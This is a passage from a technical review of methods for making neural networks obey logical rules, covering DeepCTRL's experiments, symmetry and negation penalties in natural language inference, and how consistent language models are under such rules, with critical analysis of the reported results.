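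Zhang and colleagues also use much larger steps. In a test on German credit data, they rescaled the feature for checking account balance to run from 0 to 1, with higher values for lower balances, and created perturbed copies of customers by adding a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty applied to customers whose original value was above 0.75. If the random numbers are uniform, more than three quarters of these customers' copies have a value above 1. Large steps avoid the narrow band, but they train the network to obey the rule partly on values outside the range of the data.

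### Chains of small steps

Small steps are less of a limitation for a monotonic rule, because the rule applies to every pair of inputs, whatever the starting value. In the example above, a monotonic penalty would apply to the drop from 0.5 to 0.2, since an increase of 10% takes the patient from 110 to 121. Small steps can also combine to cover a larger one. If the predicted risk does not fall from 120 to 132, from 132 to 145 or from 145 to 150, it cannot be lower at 150 than at 120.

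The chain holds only if every link holds, and training does not check every link. Each pair starts from a real record, so the program compares a patient at 120 with a copy at 132, but it starts a pair at 132 only if the data contain a patient with that pressure. If that patient differs in age or weight, the pair checks the link for a different person. For the original patient, whether the links from 132 upwards hold depends on how well the network generalises. Small violations can also add up. If the prediction drops by 0.002 on each of three links, it drops by 0.006 over the whole chain.

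Longer steps would check more of the range directly, but they reduced accuracy when Seo and colleagues varied the upper limit on the step in the heart disease task. Raising the limit made the classifier less accurate at every strength above zero, and the loss grew with α. The largest steps slightly worsened the results even near α = 0. Very small steps, however, give the rule encoder little to learn. Seo and colleagues chose the 10% limit based on these tests.

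Their explanation is that a longer step makes the difference between the two outputs larger, which increases the rule loss and gives the rule more influence. The experiment therefore changed both the distance over which the network learns the rule and the effective weight of the penalty. Dividing each difference by its step size would have separated the two effects. The experiment also measured only accuracy and cross-entropy, so it does not show whether longer steps made the network obey the rule over a wider range.

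### The cost of the second run

Seo and colleagues treat running the copies through the network as one extra forward pass. They expect it to add little training time because the backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on the parameters, takes most of that time. In their measurements, one pass through the sales data took 2.32 seconds with DeepCTRL and 2.31 seconds without it. For the heart disease data, the times were 3.45 seconds with DeepCTRL and 3.33 seconds without it.

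These figures are probably too low for larger networks. The rule loss depends on the outputs of both runs, so the backward pass has to go through both, but Seo and colleagues' formula counts only one backward pass. Each encoder in the sales model has only about 6,000 parameters. With networks that small, fixed overhead such as loading the data can take up much of the time and hide the extra computation.

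### "Higher" becomes "not lower"

The rule in the heart disease experiment requires predicted risk to be strictly higher when blood pressure is higher. But the pair penalty applies only when predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises, so a rule encoder that ignores blood pressure has a rule loss of zero.

In DeepCTRL, turning up the rule strength α can weaken the relationship that the rule describes. Suppose the data encoder has learned from the labels to raise the score by 0.03 per point of pressure, while the rule encoder does not respond to pressure. The score then rises by 0.03 per point at α = 0, by 0.015 at α = 0.5 and not at all at α = 1. The penalty would stay at zero throughout.

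Zhang and colleagues make the penalty strict by adding a margin. They tested several margins on the same heart disease data, using three rules (on blood pressure, age and body mass index) and only 0.1% of the training data (about seven patients). The network without rules classified 56.6% of the test patients correctly. Accuracy rose to 63.4% with rules but no margin, and to 68.6% and 68.9% with margins of 0.01 and 0.05. With a margin of 0.1, it was 67.1%. The margin may have helped because, when labels are this scarce, a rule that only forbids the prediction from falling leaves the network free to ignore the feature. With all the training data, the rules barely changed accuracy (73.2% against 73.1%).

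When the steps are random, some pairs will always fall short of a fixed margin, because a very small step changes a continuous network's output very little. The penalty can therefore never reach zero for every pair. Making the margin proportional to the step size would remove this problem.

### From a population to one altered individual

In the sales task, Seo and colleagues start from the rule that an item's price and its sales should have a negative correlation coefficient over many weeks. For the penalty, they replace this with the rule that predicted sales should not rise when the program raises the price in a single record and changes nothing else. They say they made this change because computing the coefficient at every training step takes a lot of computation, and because the single-record rule lets them control the size of the price increase.

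The two rules are not equivalent. Suppose a shop sells 50 ice creams at 2.00 and 46 at 2.20 in two winter weeks, then 90 at 3.00 and 86 at 3.20 in two summer weeks. In each season, the higher price goes with four fewer sales. Over all four weeks, though, price and sales have a correlation of +0.96, because the shop charges more in summer, when demand is high. A network that takes the season into account can obey the single-record rule perfectly on data that break the correlation rule.

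Price and sales can also be negatively correlated even if customers pay no attention to price, for example because a shop cuts its prices before holidays, when it would sell more anyway. The correlation is real, but it does not justify a rule about what happens to sales when only the price changes. The rules agree only in simpler cases. If price were the network's only input and predicted sales always fell as it rose, the predictions would necessarily be negatively correlated with price.

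The blood-pressure rule has the same gap. Seo and colleagues justify it by the strong association between systolic pressure and cardiovascular disease, and in their data more than 70% of the patients above 129.5 have the disease. A healthy patient at 150 goes against this pattern across patients but is not a counterexample to the monotonic rule, because that patient's risk might still be lower at 120. The association also reflects the effects of anything that tends to rise with systolic pressure, such as age and diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Both are inputs to the network, and the program leaves them unchanged in the copy. The penalty therefore requires that raising systolic pressure alone not lower the predicted risk, and the association among patients does not establish this.

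## What DeepCTRL's three experiments show

Seo and colleagues tested DeepCTRL on three rules that differ in how often they are true. A pendulum with friction always loses energy. A higher price reduces sales for some shop items more than for others. Higher blood pressure usually goes with heart disease, but they assembled one group of patients in which it mostly does not. In each experiment they compared DeepCTRL with an ordinary network with a data encoder and a decision block but no rule encoder, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

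### A pendulum that must lose energy

A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. Its state consists of the angle and angular speed of each arm, and the network had to predict the state a tenth of a second later. Seo and colleagues simulated 30,000 of these steps, with friction and a little measurement noise, and used 18,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 9,000 for testing. The rule is that the predicted energy must not exceed the current energy. It applies to a single prediction, so this experiment uses no perturbed pairs.

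Even a very accurate network can break this rule often, because friction removes so little energy in a tenth of a second. Over 100 steps plotted by Seo and colleagues, the energy stays roughly between 7.25 and 7.55 units, so friction removes at most about 0.003 units per step on average. If a unit mass swings on an arm of unit length at 2 radians per second and the network overestimates its speed by 0.003, the predicted energy is too high by 0.006, twice what friction removes. The average errors in the experiment were roughly between 0.0015 and 0.005, so mistakes of this size were common.

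The verification ratio counts any rise in energy as a violation, however small, but does not count predictions in which energy falls too much. A network that always predicted a pendulum hanging motionless would therefore get a perfect ratio.

On the validation data, DeepCTRL's error was lowest at a rule strength of 0.2, where about 60% of its predictions obeyed the rule, a law of physics. To obey the rule on more than 90% of validation steps, it needed a strength above 0.6, which made its predictions less accurate. Seo and colleagues report that DeepCTRL had a lower error and a higher verification ratio than the ordinary network at every strength.

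Seo and colleagues also trained networks with fixed penalty weights λ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and all three had lower errors and higher verification ratios than the network without a rule. The best of them was about as accurate as DeepCTRL at its best rule strength, or slightly less so. DeepCTRL's main benefit here was that one trained network offered the whole range of compromises between accuracy and obeying the rule.

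### From 90% on validation data to 80% on test data

Seo and colleagues also simulated a user who wants a certain level of obedience to the rule. They chose each method's setting on the validation data and then measured the verification ratio on the test data. The methods included a fixed penalty and the Lagrangian Dual Framework, which uses a multiplier instead of a fixed penalty weight.

| Method | Setting chosen on validation data | Ratio on test data |
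|---|---|---|
| DeepCTRL | Rule strength that gives over 90% | 80.2% |
| Fixed penalty | Penalty weight that gives over 90% | 71.6% |
| Lagrangian method | Settings with the highest ratio | about 50% |

*Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* says that a rule strength above 0.6 "guarantees" the 80.2% ratio on the test set. But that ratio was measured after the strength was chosen. A user choosing the strength would have had only the validation figure of over 90%, which turned out to be too high. The predicted energy rose on about 1,780 of the 9,000 test steps, and each of those steps is a counterexample to the claim that the network obeys the rule. From validation to test, the share of violations rose from under 10% to 19.8%. With the fixed penalty, it almost tripled, to 28.4%. These figures could change again on another 9,000 steps.

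Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of ten points. A ratio of 90% measured on 3,000 independent validation steps would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, which a user could allow for by aiming for about 91%. But each state of the simulation leads to the next, so the steps are not independent. At ten steps per second, 3,000 consecutive steps cover only five minutes of motion. A double pendulum moves chaotically, so during the test period it may move in ways that were rare in those five minutes. If the three sets followed each other in time, friction would also have left the pendulum with less energy in the last one. Seo and colleagues do not explain the drop.

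The comparison with the fixed penalty may depend on the chosen penalty weight, which Seo and colleagues do not report. In a blog post about the method, they say that raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the verification ratio from 0.7 to 0.9 without lowering the error. If those ratios are for the test data, the network with 71.6% was probably the one with λ = 0.1. The network with λ = 1 would presumably have met the 90% validation target too, and obeyed the rule on more test steps than DeepCTRL did at its chosen strength. DeepCTRL could also have reached a higher ratio with a higher α. The difference between 80.2% and 71.6% may therefore come mostly from where each method happened to cross 90% on the validation data.

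Seo and colleagues selected one version of the Lagrangian method for its low error on the validation data and another for how often it obeyed the rule there. Oddly, on the test data, the version selected for accuracy had a higher error than the other methods, while the version selected for obeying the rule had a lower error than the other methods but broke the rule in half of its predictions. They conclude that the method is very sensitive to its settings. Because the results are so unstable, this comparison is weak evidence of how well Lagrange multipliers work in general.

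### Choosing the rule strength without labels

A user can check the energy rule on new data without knowing the correct answers, because the check needs only the current state and the prediction. Seo and colleagues used this to choose the rule strength, α. On the labelled validation data, the error was lowest at α = 0.2, where about 60% of predictions obeyed the rule. On the test data, DeepCTRL reached 60% at α = 0.4, which also gave the lowest test error, so matching the ratio worked better than keeping α at 0.2.

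The DeepCTRL paper calls the verification ratio a robust guide for choosing α without labels, but shows this for only one task and one new dataset. The method also assumes that the lowest error occurs at the same ratio in the old and new data. This is plausible for a law of physics that holds everywhere. But when a rule is true more often in one population than in another, the most accurate network should obey it more often in the first, so a ratio learned from one would be the wrong target for the other. The other two experiments use rules of this kind.

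### A higher price should lower sales

The retail data come from M5, a public sales forecasting task. Seo and colleagues predicted an item's total weekly sales from 13 inputs, including its price. They trained on 22,543 records from the first 273 weeks, validated on 700 records from the next four weeks, and tested on 700 records from the last four.

They trained separate models on three groups of items, in which price changes and sales changes had a correlation below −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. As defined, the groups overlap, since an item with a correlation of −0.35 belongs to all three.

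In the first group, the ordinary network had a mean absolute error of 0.041 and DeepCTRL had an error of 0.042. Weekly sales are whole numbers, so these errors must be in rescaled units. DeepCTRL had the lower error in the other two groups. Seo and colleagues give those results only as plots, whose scales run from 0.044 to 0.050 for the second group and from 0.026 to 0.034 for the third. DeepCTRL's advantage was therefore less than 0.01 in both. The Lagrangian method did well on the second group and badly on the third.

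The best rule strength increased with the strength of the correlation. It was 0.45 in the second group, lower in the first and higher in the third. Seo and colleagues call this hypothesis testing, because a user can try different strengths and take the best one as a sign of how well a proposed rule fits the data. The method has no threshold for rejecting a rule and no known rate of false alarms, so it is not a statistical test. The evidence for the pattern is also limited to three overlapping groups and small differences in error over a four-week test period.

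α is also hard to read as a measure of the rule because raising it replaces the whole output of the data encoder with that of the rule encoder, including whatever each has learned about the season or the item's usual sales. If the rule encoder predicts the season badly, the best α will be low even if the rule is true. A user who only wants to know whether price and sales are negatively correlated can compute the correlation directly, as Seo and colleagues did to form the groups.

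### Items on which the rule fails

Seo and colleagues then applied the models trained on the second group to other items without retraining. On the first group, where the correlation can be weaker, the ordinary network's error was 0.05 and DeepCTRL's was 0.045. The best α fell from 0.45 to 0.3. They describe the first group as unseen, although by their definition it includes every item in the second group.

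DeepCTRL had an advantage in this comparison because its rule strength, α, could be tuned on the new items, while the ordinary network had nothing to tune. Finding the strength with the lowest error required the actual sales of those items. A shop with those figures could also use them to correct the ordinary network, for example by shifting or rescaling its predictions, but the experiment includes no such baseline.

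Two other groups, labelled 0.2 and 0.3, contained items whose sales were positively correlated with price. The best rule strength (α) for both was 0, which makes sense because the rule doesn't describe these items. Even at α = 0, the predictions were not good, with plotted errors starting at about 0.10, at least twice those for the group on which the models had trained.

Turning off the rule encoder leaves the data encoder in place. The data encoder was trained on items whose sales tended to fall as prices rose, so it had learned much the same thing as the rule from their labels. Users can adjust α after training to reduce the influence of the rule penalty, but this does not remove what the network learned from unsuitable data.

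### Patients who fit the rule and patients who do not

The third experiment uses 70,000 patient records, half of them from people with cardiovascular disease. The network uses 11 features, such as age, cholesterol and smoking, to predict whether a patient has the disease. The rule is that higher systolic pressure means higher risk.

Seo and colleagues call a patient *usual* if the patient has a pressure of at least 129.5 and the disease, or a pressure below 129.5 and no disease. All other patients are *unusual*. They mixed the two kinds in different proportions to make one source population and three target populations, and took the training data from the source population.

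| Population | Usual patients | Unusual patients | Share usual | Best rule strength α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6,007 | 14,018 | 30% | 0 |
| Target 1 | 20,000 | 6,009 | 77% | 1 or higher |
| Target 2 | 6,000 | 6,009 | 50% | between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 4,000 | 6,009 | 40% | about 0.5 |

A doctor who diagnosed the disease in everyone with a pressure of at least 129.5, and in nobody else, would be correct for 77% of the patients in Target 1 but only 30% of those in the source. Seo and colleagues say that the source data do not always follow the rule, but most source patients have the opposite label from the one this threshold gives.

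The ordinary network had a lower error on the source test patients than DeepCTRL did at any rule strength α, because DeepCTRL's penalty discouraged it from learning that high blood pressure went with less disease. Learning this could improve predictions because the test patients came from the same mixture as the training patients. DeepCTRL's error increased steadily as α rose towards 1.

The source is also much further from the original data than Target 1 is. The source and one target together contain 20,027 unusual patients, and a 70/30 split of that number gives 14,018 and 6,009. The three targets therefore probably share the same 6,009 unusual patients. If so, about 71% of the original 70,000 patients are usual, close to the 77% in Target 1. In that case, the experiment involves training on an artificial population in which the rule mostly fails and testing on one close to the real data.

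This change is much harsher than most users would face. A hospital's patients may be older or heavier than those in the training data, but the relationship between blood pressure and heart disease would seldom reverse. A milder version might occur at a clinic where most of the patients with heart disease already take drugs that lower blood pressure.

### Why raising α helped on the target populations

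On Target 1, the error fell steadily as α rose from 0 to 1 and kept falling up to 1.4, beyond the range of strengths used in training. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepCTRL had learned the rule effectively, but the same result could appear even if the rule encoder had learned nothing about blood pressure.

Suppose the data encoder has learned from the source to lower the model's score by 0.02 for each extra point of pressure, and the rule encoder ignores pressure. Because the data encoder has a weight of 1 − α, the score then changes by −0.02 × (1 − α) per point:

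| α | Change in score per point of pressure |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.4 | +0.008 |

Raising α to 1 removes a relationship learned from the source data that is wrong for Target 1. Above 1, the weight on the data encoder is negative, so the model reverses that relationship and predicted risk begins to rise with pressure. These effects alone could explain why the error on Target 1 keeps falling until α reaches 1.4. Seo and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by raising the pressure in the test records and measuring how the predictions changed at α = 1, where only the rule encoder contributes.

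The size of the errors fits this less favourable explanation, though it doesn't prove it. A model that predicts a risk of 0.5 for everyone has a cross-entropy of 0.693 on any population. The plotted scale for Target 1 runs from 0.65 to 0.95, so the best setting was at most slightly better than that model. For Target 2 the scale runs from 0.68 to 0.74, which leaves even less room for improvement. So increasing the rule strength seems mainly to have turned misleading predictions into nearly uninformative ones.

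A much simpler model would have done better on Target 1. Predicting a risk of 77% for everyone with a pressure of at least 129.5, and 23% for everyone else, gives a cross-entropy of about 0.54. Setting those percentages requires knowing how many patients in Target 1 are usual, which the network could not learn from the source. But choosing the best α also requires information about the target population.

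### Knowing which α to use

A user cannot tell whether a patient is usual without knowing whether the patient has the disease, which is what the network is supposed to predict. For the same reason, a user cannot tell from records without diagnoses whether a population is more like the source or Target 1. Two hospitals could have identical distributions of age, blood pressure and cholesterol and still need different rule strengths.

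Seo and colleagues found the best α for each target by comparing errors on patients whose diagnoses they knew. A hospital could do the same with a sample of diagnosed patients, and it would need fewer patients to choose α than to train a new network. It could also base the choice on outside knowledge, such as a local study of blood pressure and heart disease. Without either, changing α could easily make the predictions worse, since moving α towards 1 lowered the error on Target 1 but raised the error on the source.

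"Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations" says that DeepCTRL can adapt to new data without labels, but only the pendulum experiment supports this. The verification ratio for the blood-pressure rule could also be computed without labels, because it compares two predictions for the same patient. But it would measure only how often the network obeys the rule, and the user needs to know how well the rule holds for the new patients.

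Seo and colleagues also suggest adapting the rule strength to each case, since the best balance between rule and data can vary. In their experiments, they choose one α for each group of items or patients. To set a different strength for each patient, a hospital would need to predict, before the diagnosis, which patients the rule fits.

### Missing measurements and later work

Seo and colleagues say that DeepCTRL significantly increases the verification ratio, but they measure that ratio only on the pendulum. For sales and heart disease, the two tasks that use perturbed pairs, they report only prediction errors. Their blog post omits the sales experiment and also gives only cross-entropy for heart disease. These results do not show how often a network trained with the pair penalty obeys its rule, even on a sample of test inputs.

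The DeepCTRL paper could easily have measured how well the network follows the blood-pressure rule by raising each test patient's pressure by a fixed amount, such as 10 points, and counting how often the predicted risk fell, stayed level or rose. Reporting these three shares at several values of α would have shown whether α controls the rule as the energy results suggest, and whether the network had learned to raise the risk or only to ignore the pressure.

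Prediction error can't replace this count. On the source patients, the error increased with α, which would happen if the network obeyed the rule more often, but also if the rule encoder were worse at predicting disease. On Target 1, a falling error is equally ambiguous, for the reasons above.

The published code may make the pendulum experiment the easiest to repeat. Ecosyste.ms' *Controllable deep learning* (2021), a software catalogue entry, describes what appears to be the method's code. The instructions include a training command and a pointer to the data generator for the pendulum, but for the sales and heart disease tasks they only link to the public datasets.

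A search found no independent replications of the three experiments. Glauer, West and colleagues (2022) discuss DeepCTRL as related work in *ESC-Rules* but did not run it on their data. Their system learns readable rules for predicting how well programmes help people to stop smoking. They say that DeepCTRL's rules narrow the range of models that training can produce and improve generalisation, but they point out that a person has to write each rule by hand, whereas their system draws constraints from an existing database of concepts. The closest thing to a follow-up is Zhang and colleagues' study of classification rules, described in the previous section, which extends the pair penalty and uses the same heart disease records. Seo and colleagues left extensive tests on other datasets to future work.

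## Symmetry and negation rules for pairs of texts

A program can perturb a numeric input, such as a patient's blood pressure, by raising it a few points. It can't change text this way, but it can swap two sentences, negate one of them or replace a word with its opposite. A rule can specify how the network's answer should then change.

Much of the research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). "John is on a train to Berlin" contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin" in either order, because the two cannot both be true at the same time. Entailment may not hold in reverse. "Two people are surfing in the ocean" entails "There are people outside", but people can be outside without surfing.

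The symmetry is a property of the relation between the two sentences, and a rule that swaps words within one sentence may be false. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives the example "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness", which means something very different when "mental" and "physical" are swapped.

### A penalty on the two orderings

The network takes a premise P and a hypothesis H and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. Let c(P, H) be the probability of contradiction. Swapping the sentences produces a perturbed pair. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, use the same pair penalty as for a monotonic rule, max(0, c(P, H) − c(H, P)). Summed over both directions, this penalty equals the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019),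 in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, derive a similar penalty, |ln c(P, H) − ln c(H, P)|, from a general translation of logical formulas into losses.

| c(P, H) | c(H, P) | Difference | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 3.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20, the network predicts a contradiction in only one order. Training can close the gap by raising the 0.20 or lowering the 0.90, and the penalty is the same whichever is right. If people have labelled the original pair as a contradiction, the task loss keeps the 0.90 high and the penalty raises the other probability towards it, but without a label, nothing in training favours the correct answer.

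When the probabilities of contradiction are 0.020 and 0.001, the network predicts no contradiction in either order, so its predictions satisfy the rule. But the logarithmic penalty is twice as large as before, because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

The penalty is zero when c is the same in both orders, but the verdicts can still break the rule. Suppose c is 0.45 in both orders. If the network gives entailment 0.30 and neutral 0.25 in the first order, the verdict is contradiction. If it gives them 0.05 and 0.50 in the reversed order, the verdict is neutral. The network can also be wrong in both orders without breaking any rule, as when c is 0.05 both times for the two sentences about Berlin.

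### Training on the worst violations

Minervini and Riedel tested three neural networks on SNLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses for given premises. Besides symmetry, their rules require that every sentence entail itself and that entailment be transitive (if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C).

The method searches for rule violations rather than relying on those already in the data. It edits ordinary sentences by changing a word or adding or removing a phrase, and looks for edits that increase the penalty. A separate language model filters out implausible sentences. In one case, the search started with "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". Changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.92. Training then minimises the task loss plus λ times the penalty on the pairs found, with a new search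 for every mini-batch.

To test the result, they picked the 100 SNLI test pairs on which each original network broke the rules most and labelled the reversed copies by hand.

| Network | Symmetry violations before | SNLI test accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on its 100 worst pairs and their copies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 46.2% | 80.99%, 81.12% | 51.5%, 92.5% |
| DAM | 16.7% | 86.29%, 86.43% | 47.4%, 83.3% |
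| ESIM | 9.8% | 87.25%, 87.55% | 52.1%, 78.1% |

The violation rates in the table are shares of the SNLI training pairs that the network classified as contradictions. Minervini and Riedel report the rates after training only in a plot, which covers ESIM on SNLI test pairs and shows a sharp drop in violations. Ordinary test accuracy barely changed.

The large gains on the worst pairs are partly due to selection, since each network began with the pairs it handled most inconsistently. When another network picked the 100 pairs, the gains were smaller but still substantial, between 9.5 and 29 percentage points. People had labelled both orders of these pairs, so the networks became more accurate as well as more consistent.

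### Fewer violations through fewer contradictions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI. They measured violations on 100,000 pairs of photo captions drawn at random from the same topic. These pairs have no labels, but checking symmetry doesn't require any.

Two rates measure how often a network breaks the symmetry rule for contradiction. The global rate counts violations as a share of all pairs, and the conditional rate counts them as a share of the pairs that the network calls a contradiction in at least one order. A network can lower the global rate by rarely predicting contradiction, and the conditional rate helps to reveal this.

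They then trained the network with penalties on three kinds of unlabelled data: reversed copies of the labelled pairs, 100,000 other caption pairs, and 100,000 caption triples for transitivity. Each row below adds one of these, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Training material | Symmetry violations, global | Symmetry violations, conditional | Transitivity violations, global | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
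|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| + reversed copies | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| + caption pairs | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| + caption triples | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 90.2% | 84.2% |

The global violation rate fell by more than 90% with no loss of accuracy. But of the pairs that the final network labelled contradictory in at least one order, one in four did not get that label in the other order.

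The full counts for one run explain the difference. Before training with the penalties, the network classified 26,803 of the 100,000 pairs as contradictions in at least one order, and 16,091 of those broke the rule. Afterwards, it classified 5,327 that way, and 1,302 of those broke the rule. If 60% of such pairs had still broken the rule, violations would have fallen to about 3,200 just because there were fewer contradiction verdicts. The number of pairs classified as neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425. Li and colleagues expected this, because two random captions are usually unrelated. But the caption pairs have no labels, so nobody can tell how many of the new verdicts are correct.

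Transitivity shows the same pattern. If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. When the network's first two predictions met these conditions, its third broke the rule 49.6% of the time before training with penalties and 46.5% afterwards. The violation rate across all cases still fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, because the conditions were met less often.

Li and colleagues note that without any labelled pairs, the penalties can make the model predict neutral for every pair, which is analogous to predicting the same risk for every patient.

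### Opposite questions

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) applied symmetry and transitivity to comparison questions in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*. If a question asks whether the sun looks larger from Mercury or from Earth, the answer must switch from Mercury to Earth when "larger" becomes "smaller". Their program creates such reversed questions with a dictionary of 64 pairs of opposites, or by adding or removing "not". For transitivity, it joins two questions about causes. For example, if a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

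These copies have labels, unlike the reversed captions, because the program can work out the new answer from the old one. Asai and Hajishirzi could therefore add the copies to the training data as ordinary examples, with or without a penalty. The penalty for a question and its opposite is the absolute difference between the log probabilities that the network gives the two correct answers. It is zero, for example, if the network gives both a probability of 0.1.

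They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three datasets. WIQA's questions are about causes and effects, QuaRel's are about physical comparisons, and HotpotQA's are about facts in encyclopedia articles.

| Dataset | Measure | No rules | Labelled copies | Copies and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | Test accuracy | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| | Violations | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
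| QuaRel | Test accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| | Violations | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| HotpotQA | F1 score on development data | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| | Violations | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

The violation rates appear to be measured on held-out development questions paired with copies edited in the same ways as in training. Most of the improvement came from the labelled copies. Adding the penalty helped somewhat on QuaRel, made almost no difference on WIQA and slightly worsened both measures on HotpotQA. Asai and Hajishirzi also tried the penalty without new copies on WIQA, which already contains some related questions, and violations fell only from 12.0% to 11.4%. When a program can compute the correct answer for an altered copy, training on that answer seems to achieve most of what the penalty would.

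### Training larger language models

A language model asked for facts can contradict itself in more ways than a three-way classifier can. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) found that LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.9 that a statement is true and 0.8 that its negation is true. If we treat the two answers as independent, the probability that exactly one of them is "true" is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the loss is 1.35. If the probability for the negation falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.20. The loss is also 0.20 if the model gets both answers wrong, giving 0.1 for a true statement and 0.9 for its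 false negation.

Calanzone and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA-2 7B on negation, on implication (if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal) or on both. The implication loss also includes the known truth value of the first statement, so it trains the model to match the facts too. They tested the models on statements left out of training.

| Trained on | Factual accuracy (F1) | Negation rule obeyed | Implication rule obeyed |
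|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The rule columns show verification ratios, which are based on comparing the model's answers with each other. Training on only one rule made the model break the other more often than before. After training on implication, the model was almost always right about plain statements, but it gave a statement and its negation the same truth value in 99% of cases. Training on both rules avoided this but lowered factual accuracy compared with training on implication alone.

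Other methods put the rule into the training examples or into a reward. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures whether a model that compares two items gives the same verdict when their order changes, and whether its preferences are transitive and stay consistent when the comparison is negated. REPAIR, a method summarised in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), combines noisy comparisons into a ranking and trains the model on comparisons that agree with that ranking. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model when its verdict on a set of rules agrees with its verdicts on the individual rules.

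### Rules and topics absent from training

Consistency with a rule often carries over to new topics. Calanzone and colleagues trained another model, Macaw-Large, on facts about seven kinds of things and tested it on 85. The share of implications it obeyed rose from 0.83 to 0.99. They also trained LLaMA-2 7B on six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and asked about 432 subclasses. It obeyed the negation rule more often than before (0.42, up from 0.26), but it obeyed reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird", less often (0.59, down from 0.84).

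Training on one type of rule improves compliance with other types much less reliably, as the clash between negation and implication shows. However, Li and colleagues found that symmetry penalties alone reduced transitivity violations from 4.5% to 1.3%, though the shift towards neutral verdicts probably explains part of the drop. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the rules the model will need, or on all the rules together if in doubt.

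Networks can fail to generalize even within the same type of rule. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained on logical formulas handled most new formulas well but struggled with negated operators that were missing from their training. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* reports that models trained to imitate consistent reasoning tended to do poorly on new scenarios, which is one reason the paper uses reinforcement learning.

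The best recent result on new topics comes from Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They require the model's answer to a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" to differ from its answer to the same question without "not". For each pair of questions, they measure how "not" changes the model's scores for possible answers, then exaggerate the change until another answer leads by a margin, which is larger the more confident the model was in its original answer. They train the model towards these new scores and penalise changes to its answers to questions without "not".

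After training on one dataset, Gemma 3 12B changed 97% of its answers under negation on that dataset's held-out questions, up from 58%. On five other datasets, including questions about images, the share rose from 47% to 85%. Average scores on general ability tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

### How often current models break these rules

Without this training, language models still often fail on negation. Yoon and colleagues gave eight models negated versions of questions the models had answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The rates for all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

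Error rates depend heavily on the task. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models with the best overall scores generally handled negation well in short arguments, with exceptions such as GPT-4o. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on sentences from mathematical papers. GPT-4 labelled 41.4% of the pairs it had itself written to be neutral as entailments. There were only 3 errors in 2,312 tests of whether a sentence entails itself. One of Minervini and Riedel's networks failed that test on 24% of sentences in 2018, although those sentences were everyday descriptions.

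Rewording a problem with an opposite relation, such as changing "A came before B" to the equivalent "B came after A", can also lower accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote some premises of ordering problems in this way. GPT-5 solved 90.5% of the problems when the rewritten premises came from the end of the chain of comparisons, and 82.8% when the same number were scattered along it.

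Larger models are not always more consistent. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, studied 12 models trained only to predict text, not to answer questions. Under the negation rule, "dog" should be a plausible ending for exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". The models satisfied this rule better than chance on only 16% to 23% of examples, and size made little difference. On transitivity, the Gemma 3 models' score fell from 81% at 270 million parameters to 40% at 12 billion. The larger ones tended to give the specific statement a higher probability than the broader one it implies. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall.

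### Consistent and wrong

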